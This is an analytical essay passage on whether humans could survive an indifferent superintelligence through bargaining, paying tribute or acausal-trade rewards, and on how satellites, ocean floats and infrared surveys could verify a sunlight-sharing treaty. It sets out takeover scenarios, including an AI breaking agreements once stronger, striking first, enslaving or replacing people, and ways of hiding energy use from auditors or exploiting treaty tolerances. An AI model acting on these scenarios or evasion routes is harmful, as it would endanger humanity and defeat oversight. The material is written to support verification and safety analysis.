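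On these terms, a patient AI would accept a month's delay to keep Earth liveable until its risk of defeat fell below 1.5 × 10^-11, the fraction of its prospects the delay would lose. If the risk started at 1% and halved each time the AI's industry doubled, that would take about 29 doublings, or five months if industry doubled every five days. If the AI discounted the future at 4% a year, a month's delay would lose it 0.33% of its prospects, and it would stop having a reason to make peace after about eight days (own calculations). The AI might be able to move most of its industry off Earth in five months, but almost certainly not in eight days.

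Even the patient AI could sign an agreement, wait until it was stronger and then break it. Goldstein calls this a power shift, and political scientists regard it as a major cause of war. If the two sides in the table were evenly matched today, humans might settle for half. Once the AI was 99.9% sure of winning, it would have no reason to let them keep more than 1.1%. People who saw this coming would do better to fight at once for an expected 40%, and an AI that expected them to fight would have a reason to strike first.

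Some concessions would shift power toward the AI. Goldstein's example is a right for AIs to improve themselves, since any compromise on it makes the AI stronger in the next round of talks. Permission to launch industry into space would also strengthen the AI, but a division that gave humans Earth and the AI everything else would have to include it.

It is also unclear how people could make the AI keep its word. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that people could not punish a superintelligence that broke a deal. They might build a device that would destroy something the AI valued if they died, but this would deter the AI only until most of its property was elsewhere. Goldstein's main remedy is to cap increases in AI capabilities, which would stop the ceiling from falling but would also mean not building a superintelligence.

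Bargaining might also fail because the two sides disagree about who would win a war. Suppose the AI thought it had a 99% chance of winning, humans thought the chances were even, and both expected a war to destroy a fifth of the resources at stake. The AI would insist on at least 79% and humans on at least 40%, which add up to about 119%, so no split could satisfy both (own calculation). Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war, and many people would doubt that a machine could be an opponent at all.

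Humans could therefore win a large share by bargaining, perhaps even galaxies. But unless something bound the AI to the agreement afterwards, they would keep that share only about as long as they could do the AI serious harm.

### Paying tribute

Rulers far stronger than their subjects have usually taxed them instead of taking everything. Thompson argues that a superintelligence might do the same. In Thompson's model, the AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips, which require zinc that humans own.

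If a government can punish theft, Thompson argues, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then supposes that there is no such protection and that several AIs each control a territory, with people able to move some of their production to a rival's. An AI that takes everything drives its producers away, so it may prefer to take only part of their output. Finally, Thompson considers a single AI ruler with no rivals. It still has what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest in its subjects' output, because if it takes everything this year, they will have little reason to produce zinc next year.

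In both cases the AI compares one large haul with a smaller income that continues. Let S be what it gets by taking everything, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T what it gets each year by skimming or taxing. Let δ be the value it places today on one unit of zinc that it will receive next year. It prefers the steady income when

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the right-hand side is 60/90, or about 0.67 (own calculation). An AI that valued next year's zinc at only two-thirds of this year's would still tax. Thompson expects a machine that can copy itself and has no natural lifespan to be far more patient than that.

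In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI meets people only once and so has no future income to protect. Thompson borrows a solution from Peter Leeson's research on traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing, and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. Thompson concludes that unrestrained theft occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

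All of this depends on humans being the best available source of zinc. If the AI could instead seize the mines and run them with robots, earning m each year, m would replace s in the condition. If m is 50, the right-hand side becomes 60/50, or 1.2, which δ cannot reach because it is always below 1. Whenever robots would earn more from the mines than the tax on human miners brings in, the AI gains more by taking the mines, however patient it is (own calculation). Patience, which protects people in Thompson's model, would then give the AI a reason to replace them.

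The threat to stop working fails for the same reason. The ore is already in the ground and sunlight arrives whether or not anyone works, so an AI with robots could mine its own zinc even if people left none for it to steal. Fleeing to a rival AI would help only if the rival wanted human workers, and no AI would compete for them if robots could outproduce people everywhere.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans, and thinks it would have little reason to steal from them. Its industry might still do people great harm, and they might bribe it to cause less. It is doubtful that such an AI would have little reason to steal, because it could still want the land and the light. Thompson also leaves open what people could offer as a bribe once the AI could make all the same goods with fewer resources.

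Thompson's argument is therefore strongest when AIs rule an economy that still runs on human labour. In the example, people would keep somewhat more than half of what they produced, since the AI takes 40 of the 100 it could seize. That share could feed everyone, but people might still be enslaved, which Thompson says fits the model. A patient owner would feed and educate its slaves if that made them more productive. The arrangement would end when robots became the better investment, around the time wages stopped covering the cost of food.

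### Rewards from humans who succeeded

The remaining proposal does not require people to have anything the AI wants. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) suggests that they could rely on other civilisations, if humans somewhere succeed in building a friendly superintelligence. Those humans would spend some of their wealth simulating a great many societies on the verge of building one. In some of these simulations an unfriendly AI would take over, and the simulators would watch what it did.

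To earn a reward, the simulated AI would have to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, avoid harming people, and alter its own code so that it would leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. It would have to do this while still too early in its development to tell whether its world was real. The simulators would then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that refused could expect at most a server to run on. An AI that had taken over the real Earth could not be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it would also have a reason to behave well.

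Sparing people loses an AI one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is a simulation. An AI that values every planet equally should therefore spare people if the chance of being in such a simulation is above one in eleven, or about 9% (own calculation). Matolcsi would also give two planets to an AI that killed everyone but kept them running as software, and would reduce the reward with each person killed in the takeover.

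The AI would lose more than one planet by sparing Earth, as Matolcsi acknowledges, because doing so could delay its expansion. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of what it could reach, allowing for alien civilisations that might claim territory in the meantime. He thinks enough people would contribute to offer the AI a ten-millionth of humanity's future resources in return. On Armstrong and Sandberg's count, a ten-millionth is about 400 galaxies (own calculation).

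Many readers thought that the simulations were a distraction. What matters, on their view, is the underlying exchange, in which humans who succeed give something up so that humans who fail can live. Philosophers call this acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can never communicate and who each act on a prediction of what the other will do. Let P be the fraction of possible histories in which humans succeed, f the fraction of their resources they pay, and c the fraction an AI loses by sparing Earth. The AI gains from the exchange when

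P × f > (1 − P) × c

If c is a hundred-millionth and humans succeed in a tenth of histories, they need to give up about a ten-millionth of their resources. If they succeed in one history in a million, they need to give up 1%. If they succeed in fewer than one in a hundred million, even everything they own is not enough (own calculations). One commenter made the same point with two people dividing a pie, where the one who would almost certainly lose a fight for it can expect only a share proportional to their small chance of winning. The commenter argued that simulations would not increase that share, since a victorious AI could run more of them than humans and so reassure its earlier self.

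Soares, who had rejected an earlier version of this idea in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, thinks P may be far too small. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history splits into branches. Even if we are 20% sure that humanity will succeed, it may not succeed in 20% of the branches that start from today, because the outcome may already be nearly fixed. If success from here needed 75 quantum coin tosses to go the right way, humans would survive in about one branch in 4 × 10^22. He estimates that those survivors could not buy even one star for humans in the other branches, even with all their matter.

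Matolcsi replied that such long odds would make safety research pointless, since one researcher's career must change the odds by far more than that to be worthwhile. Soares said he had meant the figure as a threshold, not an estimate. He agreed that survivors would be much more common among branches that split off fifty years ago, where different people were born. But those survivors would be more distant relatives, with many more doomed populations to rescue, and AIs elsewhere would be making competing offers.

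While the two were drafting a bet for a panel of judges to settle, Soares conceded part of the argument. He had claimed that survivors would struggle to identify the right AIs to trade with, but he accepted that they could wait until a nearby alien species was about to launch an unfriendly AI and make the offer to that AI. He still thinks the scheme amounts to an AI selling its makers to aliens. Some aliens might treat the people well to honour a bargain, but others might want them for stranger reasons, so he expects futures obtained this way to be weird more often than nice.

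Greenblatt is more hopeful. In the discussion, he guessed that evolved species control about half of all resources, and thought even a thousandth might be enough to prevent the worst slaughter. If so, humanity's own chance of success matters much less, because anyone willing to rescue strangers could offer the resources in trade.

The rich survivors might not hand over the promised share. Critics doubted that anyone alive now can bind people a million years from now, any more than a child can commit an adult to spend a fortune on comic books. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of that fortune on action figures. His answer is reasonable for people with ordinary tastes, but less so for survivors who value every additional galaxy as much as the last. Matolcsi wants to make the promise now because he worries that his own future self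 might reason that way.

The first AI to take over might also ignore the offer. It might dismiss simulations as fantasy, or want something that decent simulators would refuse to provide. An AI racing its rivals might use weapons of mass destruction and accept a smaller reward, since the reward would matter little compared with the chance to win everything. Matolcsi does not think the proposal makes building such an AI safe.

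An AI that only wanted to survive might accept a much larger bargain, one that could give humans nearly everything. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that served humans and protected the old AI. Its chance of survival would be 50% if it only spared Earth, and at most 25% if it did neither. The AI might instead plan to conquer the universe and promise survival to simulated copies of its younger self, and Matolcsi does not know which it would choose.

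The basic offer would leave humans one planet. Unlike a share won by threats, this one need not shrink as the AI grows stronger, because the AI would have committed to it while still uncertain. But the promise would last only if the AI could permanently change its own goals and pass the change on to every successor, which would require it to solve much of the alignment problem for itself. If the promise held, the billion years Matolcsi asks for would end before the brightening Sun made Earth too hot.

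## Measuring the sunlight that reaches Earth

If humans had a share of the Sun's light, they would need to check that it was still arriving. A fixed amount is the easiest kind of share to check, because nobody has to measure the Sun's whole output or count an AI's collectors. Humans could measure sunlight with an instrument above the atmosphere and compare the reading with the usual 1,361 watts per square metre, allowing for the instrument's error and the Sun's natural variation.

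### Matching sunlight against electricity

The most accurate irradiance instrument in orbit is the Total Irradiance Monitor on the International Space Station. It belongs to a mission called TSIS-1, the Total and Spectral Solar Irradiance Sensor. Kopp, Harber and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithm Theoretical Basis Document*, describe how it works. Sunlight enters a silver cavity through a hole of precisely known area, and the cavity absorbs all but about 0.02% of it. An electric heater wound around the cavity holds its temperature steady. Every 50 seconds a shutter opens or closes. When it opens, the electronics cut the heater's power until the temperature is steady again, and the size of the cut equals the power of the sunlight. The irradiance is then

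E = ΔP / (A × α)

where ΔP is the cut in electrical power, A is the area of the hole and α is the fraction of light the cavity absorbs. A second cavity, shielded from the Sun, cancels out changes in the temperature of the instrument itself.

This method ties a measurement of light to volts and ohms, so the monitor does not depend on any other sunlight meter. Kopp and colleagues put its error at about 114 parts per million, or 0.16 watts per square metre. Its noise is only 4 parts per million and its drift is less than 16 parts per million a year, so it measures changes in sunlight much more precisely than the absolute amount. Its operators use one of its four cavities for daily work and rarely expose the others, so they can compare them to see how sunlight is ageing the first.

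Until about 2010 the accepted value for solar irradiance was 1,366 watts per square metre, about 0.35% too high, largely because stray light was getting into older instruments. TSIS-1 also started with an error, of 450 parts per million. Its team had assumed that heat moved through all four cavities as it did in a sister instrument, and two of the cavities disagreed by as much as 558 parts per million until a new analysis reduced the typical disagreement to 66 parts per million. Three monitors of this design overlapped in orbit and agreed within their stated errors, which Kopp and colleagues call a necessary but not a sufficient test. Because instruments of the same design can have the same flaw, a treaty should require at least two designs.

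### Instruments in orbit in 2026

TSIS-1 reached the space station in December 2017 for a five-year mission. It aims to measure total irradiance four times a day, with an absolute accuracy of 100 parts per million and a relative accuracy of 10 parts per million, according to *TSIS-1* by LASP, the University of Colorado laboratory that runs it. A presentation at the Sun Climate Symposium (2023) reported that NASA had extended the mission to 2026 and planned to launch its successor, TSIS-2, in February 2025. NASA's *TSIS-2* now gives the launch year as 2027. In June 2026, NASA chose Rocket Lab to launch it (NASA, 2026). The satellite has since passed its vacuum and vibration tests and awaits shipment to the launch site, according to the Greek news report *Η αποστολή της NASA για τη μελέτη της ηλιακής ακτινοβολίας ολοκληρώθηκε* (Skai.gr, 2026). China's FengYun-3E weather satellite, launched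 in 2021, also carries irradiance instruments.

The delay matters because two instruments have to measure the Sun at the same time before one can be calibrated to the other's scale. If TSIS-1 stopped before TSIS-2 started, scientists could compare the Sun's output before and after the gap only to within about 100 parts per million, instead of 10. The satellite record has been continuous since 1978.

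The space station is also a poor place for continuous monitoring. It spends part of each 90-minute orbit in Earth's shadow, and Kopp and colleagues attribute most of the gaps in their data to other activities on board. The sample clause limits departures in any ten minutes. The monitor could meet that standard while it faces the Sun, since its lowest-noise measurement takes 400 seconds, but uninterrupted monitoring would require several satellites, or one stationed well sunward of Earth.

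Measuring sunlight from one good vantage point is enough to cover the whole daylit side of Earth, provided nothing large sits close to the planet. Because the Sun appears half a degree wide, anything in front of it casts a blurred shadow that widens with distance. The shadow of an object more than about 1.4 million km away is wider than Earth and dims the whole planet almost evenly (own calculation). The clause gives humans all the space within 1.5 million km, so a collector that shaded one country noticeably more than another would have to be inside the zone reserved for humans.

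### The Sun's own changes

Irradiance moves constantly for natural reasons, and a breach has to stand out from them.

| Cause | Change | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's changing distance from the Sun | 3.4% either way | A year, fully predictable |
| A large group of sunspots | Up to 0.3% down | Days, up to about two weeks |
| The solar cycle | About 0.1% | 11 years |
| Venus crossing the Sun's face | 0.1% down | Hours, fully predictable |
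| Churning and pulsing of the Sun's surface | At least 0.002% | Minutes |

Sunlight at Earth varies most with distance from the Sun, but astronomers can calculate that change to better than one part in a million. Clerbaux and Velazquez Blazquez define total solar irradiance as the value at Earth's mean distance from the Sun, so published series normally remove the seasonal swing. The treaty clause should instead use the light that actually arrives, because if star lifting widened Earth's orbit, the corrected figure would omit the sunlight lost through the extra distance.

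Sunspots cause the sharpest dips in sunlight. The deepest on record, in late October 2003, was about a third of one per cent. The clause's 0.5% tolerance allows for a dip like that, but an operator could exploit it by keeping Earth 0.4% short all the time. The yearly average prevents this only if it has its own, tighter tolerance, which the solar cycle suggests should be about 0.1%.

Scientists can detect unexplained changes in sunlight smaller than 0.1% by predicting how the Sun's own output varies. The model NRLTSI2 estimates irradiance from the dark sunspots and bright patches on the Sun's disc. Clerbaux and Velazquez Blazquez compared its estimates with a record combined from many instruments, averaging the difference over 121 days at a time. The middle 95% of those averages lay between 0.12 and 0.54 watts per square metre, a spread of about 0.03% of the irradiance. An unexplained dimming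 of 0.03% that lasted for months would therefore be about the smallest slow change that scientists could confidently attribute to something other than the Sun.

### Telling collectors from sunspots

Images of the Sun's disc can distinguish a sunspot, a cooler patch of the surface, from a collector, a solid object in front of the Sun. A spot turns with the Sun and takes about thirteen days to cross the disc, while a collector orbiting at Mercury's distance crosses in hours. Spots appear mostly in a belt on either side of the equator and have strong magnetic fields, which split certain lines in the spectrum of their light. Even the dark centre of a spot gives off about a quarter as much light as its surroundings, and it looks darker in violet than in infrared. An opaque collector blocks every colour equally and has no magnetic field.

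Solar images wouldn't show small collectors individually. NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory, launched in 2010, can resolve details about one arcsecond across, which at Mercury's orbit corresponds to an object about 440 km wide (own calculation). A cloud of smaller panels would dim the whole disc evenly, sunspots included. Images would therefore reveal a few giant structures long before they affected total irradiance, while millions of small collectors would lower the irradiance monitor's reading without adding any new spots to the images.

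The shape of the dimming over time is less helpful. Bhowmick and Khaire simulated a flat circular panel that always faces its star, and found that it begins to block light slightly later than a planet of the same size, because the panel looks thin near the edge of the star's disc. Astronomers would need a very clean signal to see the difference, especially when they don't know how much the star darkens towards its edge. The effect is strong only when the panel orbits within about ten stellar radii, and Mercury orbits at 83 solar radii. Bhowmick and Khaire also list starspots among the natural features that observers might mistake for such a panel.

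Watching for dips in a star's brightness would never reveal a complete ring around its equator, because the ring always covers the same area. A ring around the Sun would be easier to detect. Nobody knows how bright a distant star was before its ring was built, but people have measured the Sun's brightness since 1978, so an instrument that measures absolute brightness would show a permanent drop.

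### Colour, flicker and heat

An operator could deliver 1,361 watts per square metre with the wrong mix of wavelengths, so the spectrum has to be measured too. TSIS-1 carries a second instrument that measures sunlight by wavelength from 200 to 2,400 nanometres, a range that holds 96% of the Sun's energy. LASP's stated goals are an absolute accuracy of 0.2% and a relative accuracy of 0.01%, with two measurements a day. That is accurate enough to enforce the clause's limit of 1% per band, but the clause extends to 2,500 nanometres, and covering the last 100 would need a slightly different instrument.

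A worse fault is that the clause starts at 300 nanometres. Ultraviolet light with wavelengths below about 240 nanometres creates the ozone layer. A filter that removed only this light would take away a tiny part of the Sun's power and satisfy every band in the clause, but the ozone that protects life on the surface would gradually thin. The clause should also cover wavelengths from 200 to 300 nanometres, with a looser tolerance because the Sun's output there changes by several per cent over the solar cycle.

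Checking whether sunlight is steady requires a faster sensor than the irradiance monitor, which averages over its 100-second shutter cycle and could miss a flicker every few seconds as large panels passed. A simple photodiode, which turns light into current almost instantly, would detect the flicker.

Measuring the swarm's waste heat requires a separate instrument, because the irradiance monitor views the Sun through a narrow opening and a swarm at Mercury's orbit would glow across a circle 46 degrees wide. A wide-view sensor turned away from Earth could measure the infrared from the rest of the sky. The natural background is very low, since the full Moon, the strongest source after the Sun, supplies only about 0.02 watts per square metre. A swarm that captured 0.01% of the Sun's output and radiated evenly in all directions would supply 0.14 watts per square metre. Limiting the swarm's infrared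 to 1 watt per square metre would keep the heat added to Earth to a global average of about 0.25 watts per square metre, roughly the effect of the solar cycle (own calculations).

### Earth's energy imbalance

All these instruments measure incoming energy. Earth's energy imbalance is the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it sends back to space, so it reflects the combined effect of every change in light and heat, including changes that nobody anticipated when drafting a clause. Greenhouse gases currently keep it positive, so Earth is gaining heat.

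Satellites estimate Earth's energy imbalance by measuring the incoming sunlight, the sunlight Earth reflects and the infrared it emits. Each outgoing flow is a hundred watts per square metre or more, and the instruments' absolute errors add up to several watts, which is more than the imbalance. The instruments track changes well, but scientists use ocean measurements to set the absolute value, because the sea absorbs about nine-tenths of the excess heat. Thousands of robotic floats sink to 2,000 metres and measure the temperature as they rise. The World Meteorological Organization's *Ocean Heat Reveals Earth's Energy Imbalance* (2026) describes how scientists combine the two kinds of measurement.

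The upper 2,000 metres of the ocean gained about 23 zettajoules (2.3 × 10²² joules) of heat in 2025, according to Space Daily's *The upper 2,000 metres of the ocean gained an estimated 23 zettajoules* (2026). That averages 1.4 watts per square metre of Earth's surface over the year (own calculation). Earth's full energy imbalance would be a little higher, since land, ice and deeper water warm too. Averages over a decade have an error of about 0.3 watts per square metre. Single years are less certain, because the main datasets differ on how much heat the ocean gained in 2025, though they all show record heat content. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) finds that the imbalance has more than doubled since 1976–1995, and EconoTimes' *WMO Says Earth's Energy Imbalance Set a 2025 Record* (2026) reports that early readings suggest a further rise in 2026.

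A 1% loss of sunlight, with no infrared to replace it, would at first take about 38 zettajoules a year out of the climate system. The ocean would go from gaining 23 zettajoules a year to losing about 15 (own calculation). Ocean floats would detect that change within a year or so, even if every satellite had failed. A 0.1% loss would remove only 4 zettajoules a year, which disagreements between datasets could easily hide, so ocean measurements can confirm a serious loss but can't give early warning of one.

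This check also depends on the satellite and ocean measurements, and *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* warns that political and funding decisions threaten both. NASA (2026) announced in November that its Terra satellite, which carries two of the instruments that measure Earth's outgoing energy, would stop collecting data after 27 years. Newer satellites carry instruments of the same kind.

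### When a loss becomes harmful

Sunlight falls on a disc but warms a whole sphere, which has four times the area, and Earth reflects about 30% of it. A 1% loss therefore reduces the energy that each square metre absorbs by

0.01 × (1,361 / 4) × (1 − 0.3) ≈ 2.4 W

on average. The usual estimate of the warming effect of doubled carbon dioxide is about 3.9 watts per square metre, so losing 1% of sunlight is like reversing three-fifths of a doubling. If a doubling eventually warms the surface by 3 °C, the loss would eventually cool it by about 1.8 °C, and a loss of 1.6% would cancel the doubling entirely (own calculations).

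In the long run, a 1% dimming would offset most or all of the warming that humans had caused by 2025, which *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* puts at 1.37 °C. It wouldn't simply undo the effects of carbon dioxide, though, because less sunlight tends to reduce rainfall and crops would have slightly less light. A 1% loss is a reasonable threshold for harm because it would change the climate by about as much as people already have, and because a swarm that had reached it would probably still be growing. In climate models, sea ice suddenly spreads all the way to the equator if the loss reaches somewhere between 6% and 10% and lasts long enough, but nothing in physics changes suddenly at 1%.

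Waste heat complicates the threshold. If the swarm returned the missing 1% of sunlight to Earth as infrared, the planet would absorb nearly all of it, about 3.4 watts per square metre. Earth would absorb 2.4 watts less sunlight, for a net gain of 1 watt (own calculation). Average temperatures might then rise even though the surface received less light. Temperature readings alone would not reveal the lost sunlight, so the clause needs separate limits for sunlight and infrared.

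### The warning time

A swarm that copies itself dims Earth very little for most of its construction. Covering the sphere at Mercury's orbit takes 4.2 × 10^16 square kilometres of collector. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre, so their swarm has to double about 55 times. If it is complete when Mercury is gone, after 31.2 years, it doubles about every 0.57 years, or seven months. If the collectors' positions are random, Earth again loses the fraction 1 − e^(−τ) of its sunlight, where the swarm's optical depth in year t is

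τ = 2^(−(31.2 − t) / 0.57)

The table applies these formulas, assuming that the swarm leaves no gap for Earth and sends its waste heat elsewhere (own calculations).

| Year | Sunlight lost | Fall in absorbed energy (W per square metre) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.02% | 0.04 | Close to the monitor's absolute error |
| 25 | 0.05% | 0.13 | Half the solar cycle |
| 26 | 0.18% | 0.43 | Less than a large sunspot dip |
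| 27 | 0.6% | 1.4 | Earth's present energy imbalance |
| 28 | 2.0% | 4.8 | More than a doubling of carbon dioxide, reversed |
| 29 | 6.7% | 16 | Models start to freeze the oceans |
| 30 | 21% | 49 | |
| 31 | 54% | 129 | |

For 27 years, people would need instruments to notice any dimming. They would then lose half their sunlight within four years, most of it in the last two. If the factories took another five years to finish the last collectors after Mercury was gone, every date would be later, but the dimming would be just as abrupt.

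Between 0.03%, the smallest slow loss that scientists could confidently separate from the Sun's own behaviour, and 1% there are

log₂(1 / 0.03) ≈ 5.1

doublings, which take 2.9 years on this schedule. An observer who relied on the 0.1% of the solar cycle would have 3.3 doublings, or just under two years. Irradiance is a late alarm in any case. At 0.03% the collectors would already have about 25,000 times Earth's surface area, and people would have had more than two decades to notice with telescopes that something was digging up Mercury. A swarm that left a proper gap would never trigger the alarm, which is correct, because the humans would still be receiving their fixed amount.

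If industry grows faster, the number of doublings stays the same but each takes less time. The last column shows how much warning observers get if they can't rule out sunspots and so wait until the loss exceeds the deepest sunspot dip on record, about 0.34% (own calculations).

| Doubling time | From 0.03% to 1% | From 0.34% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.1 years | 19 months |
| 7 months (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 2.9 years | 11 months |
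| 6 weeks | 7 months | 9 weeks |
| 5 days | 25 days | 8 days |
| 6 hours | 30 hours | 9 hours |

The middle column is too optimistic for the fastest growth, because the comparison that can detect a 0.03% loss averages over 121 days. If industry doubled every five days, the doubling time behind Christiano's month of delay, a swarm would go from undetectable to harmful before one such average was complete. Observers would have to rely on daily readings, checked against pictures of the Sun taken in the same hour. If they saw a 0.34% dip and waited two weeks to see whether it passed, as a dip caused by a sunspot would, Earth would have lost more than 2% of its sunlight by then.

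## Measuring the total: what the Sun gives and what the AI takes

Humans entitled to a percentage p of a total B would have to measure both what they receive and B itself. An irradiance monitor can show how much light reaches Earth, but that reading has to be compared with p × B, and any error in B carries over into the share. If they are owed a billionth of a total they know to within 10%, they know their share only to within 10%.

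The difficulty depends on which base the agreement names. The Sun's whole output is the easiest, because the Sun shines almost equally in every direction. Humans can multiply the reading at Earth by the area of a sphere at Earth's distance:

1,361 W/m² × 4π × (1.496 × 10^11 m)² ≈ 3.83 × 10^26 W

The power that an AI captures is much harder to measure. A swarm at Mercury's orbit that kept a moving gap open for Earth could take all but 14 millionths of the Sun's light, and sunlight at Earth would still measure 1,361 watts per square metre. Humans would have to measure the swarm itself, including the parts that radiate away from them.

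### The energy balance

Astronomers who look for alien industry around other stars have the same problem. Nine years before Wright's paper on the efficiency of Dyson spheres, Wright, Griffith and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II*, proposed a way of keeping the accounts. They express each flow of energy as a fraction of the starlight available to a civilisation and write

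α + ε = γ + ν

The left side is the energy coming in and the right side is the energy going out. The table defines the terms and gives Wright and colleagues' estimates for humanity, as fractions of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

| Term | Meaning | Humanity |
|---|---|---|
| α | Starlight that machines intercept | About 10^-7, from solar panels |
| ε | Energy from any other source, such as fossil fuels or reactors | About 10^-4 |
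| γ | Waste heat, radiated as infrared light | About 10^-4 |
| ν | Energy that leaves in any other form, such as radio beams, neutrinos or moving spacecraft | Negligible |

They add a fifth quantity, the temperature of the waste heat, which sets its colour. The equation holds only in a steady state, when the civilisation is not accumulating energy.

Suppose a swarm captures 1% of the Sun's output, has no other supply and sends nothing away except heat. Then α and γ are both 0.01, and the waste heat is 3.8 × 10^24 watts. If the radiators run at 300 kelvin, about 27 °C, each square metre sheds σT⁴, or 459 watts, where σ is the constant in the fourth-power rule for radiation. The swarm therefore needs a radiating area of

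A = γL / σT⁴ = 3.8 × 10^24 / 459 ≈ 8.3 × 10^21 m²

which is about 16 million times the surface of Earth. At Mercury's orbit, the radiators would need twenty times the area of the collectors. Bare panels that shed heat only from their own two faces would run at about 530 kelvin instead. An auditor could tell the two designs apart by colour, since heat from a surface at 300 kelvin is strongest at a wavelength near 10 micrometres and heat at 530 kelvin near 5.5 (own calculations).

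A swarm's infrared radiation is much easier to detect than the sunlight it blocks. To a distant astronomer, the Sun would look 1% dimmer in visible light but about 22 times as bright at a wavelength of 22 micrometres. Earth would receive 13.6 watts per square metre of infrared from a swarm that radiated evenly, nearly 700 times as much as from the full Moon. The solar system's natural infrared background is small, because dust between the planets re-radiates only about a ten-millionth of the Sun's light. But that is still some 220 times the sunlight that strikes Earth (own calculations), so the method suits a swarm that has grown far beyond the needs of one planet.

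An AI that wanted to keep Earth habitable would have to direct its waste heat away from the planet. This would unintentionally spoil the measurement, because instruments near Earth would record little infrared even from a very large swarm. Auditors would need detectors on several sides of the Sun, including above its poles, and would have to add up their readings.

### Where energy could hide

An auditor who measures only waste heat learns γ and has to guess the rest. The next table compares four versions of a swarm that takes 1% of the Sun's output. All figures are percentages of that output (own calculations).

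| Arrangement | Starlight taken (α) | Other supply (ε) | Other disposal (ν) | Waste heat (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain swarm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Swarm with fusion reactors | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Swarm that beams half its power away | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Swarm that beams away as much as physics allows | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

An auditor who assumed that all energy ended as heat would overstate by half the starlight taken by the swarm with reactors, and understate the last swarm's by a factor of twenty. The last row uses the Carnot limit of 95% for a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun, so at least 5% of the energy must come out as heat.

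Beams are the most likely way for energy to leave unseen, because an expanding AI would have a use for them. Lasers pushing probes towards other galaxies would send energy out of the solar system in narrow cones. Nobody outside a cone would see the light, except for the little that dust scattered sideways. An AI that launched the heaviest probes Armstrong and Sandberg consider would have a large ν for many thousands of years.

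Storage would break the steady-state assumption. Pulling Jupiter apart against its own gravity takes at least 2 × 10^36 joules, so the swarm in the example could put its whole 1% into that work for about 17,000 years (own calculation, treating Jupiter as equally dense throughout). The energy would go into lifting and moving the scattered material instead of into heat. Wright and colleagues point out that such a process has to end, since a civilisation that kept going would either scatter its whole planetary system or heat it until it glowed. But an audit that relies on the steady state could have to wait those 17,000 years.

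Energy can also become matter. If the swarm turned 95% of its power into matter and antimatter, it would make about 40,000 tonnes a second. A year's production would have the mass of a rocky asteroid 11 km across (own calculation) and would be easy to overlook. Machines might also shed energy as neutrinos, but Wright and colleagues consider this exotic because nobody knows how to build such machines.

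Colder radiators would be a less practical way to hide the heat. They would move it to longer wavelengths than searches usually cover, but at 30 kelvin the swarm in the example would need enough radiators to cover a sphere almost as wide as Uranus's orbit (own calculation). Wright and colleagues expect waste heat between 150 and 600 kelvin from civilisations with no motive to hide, because colder radiators would yield little extra work.

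Waste heat also doesn't show how well the machines use their energy. The only exception given in *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), a workshop report, is technology built to send out transmissions. A swarm that computes efficiently and one that only heats rocks would emit the same infrared if they captured the same light. Humans could therefore use infrared telescopes, within the limits above, to audit a share of "the power the AI captures" but not a share of "the useful work the AI does".

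### What infrared searches have found

In 1960 Dyson proposed looking for waste heat, but Earth's atmosphere glows at the same wavelengths, so a thorough search has to be done from space. By Wright's count, only three missions have mapped the whole sky in the mid-infrared: IRAS, AKARI and WISE. None is still operating.

Infrared surveys have ruled out some very large civilisations. Searches with IRAS showed that any waste heat around some nearby stars is at most about 1% of the star's light. From the WISE catalogue, Wright and colleagues concluded that civilisations using all the starlight of their galaxy are very rare in the nearby universe. Smaller ones are hard to exclude because dust also absorbs starlight and re-emits it as infrared. When Wright and colleagues fitted their equation to an ordinary spiral galaxy, the result looked as if aliens had converted 20% of its starlight into heat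 at 200 kelvin.

Project Hephaistos, a search led from Uppsala University, looked for partial Dyson spheres around individual stars. In 2024 it reported seven candidates among about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light-years). All seven were red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. Between 7% and 17% of their apparent light was infrared beyond what the stars themselves would emit. Project members later added three more candidates.

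Nearly all of the Project Hephaistos candidates now look like chance alignments with distant galaxies. WISE blurs together anything within 6 to 12 arcseconds, so a dusty galaxy behind a star can look like heat from the star. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) compared each star's precise position with the centre of the infrared glow and looked for faint neighbours in deeper images (*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*). Radio telescopes had already traced candidate G's infrared excess to an active galaxy more than five arcseconds from the star.

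| Candidate | Evidence of a background source |
|---|---|
| G | Radio telescopes found an active galaxy |
| D and E | The James Webb Space Telescope photographed a galaxy beside each star |
| B and C | Strong evidence in archival data |
| A | Suggestive: a nearby radio source |
| F, H and J | Marginal |
| I | None so far |

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed candidates D and E with the Webb telescope. Each star has a galaxy about one arcsecond away on the sky. At 15 micrometres, the star supplies only about 2% of the combined light for D and about 10% for E, and neither star itself shows excess infrared light. Candidate D matters most for judging the rest because the archival study had found nothing wrong with it. The lack of evidence against candidate I is therefore weak support for a Dyson sphere there.

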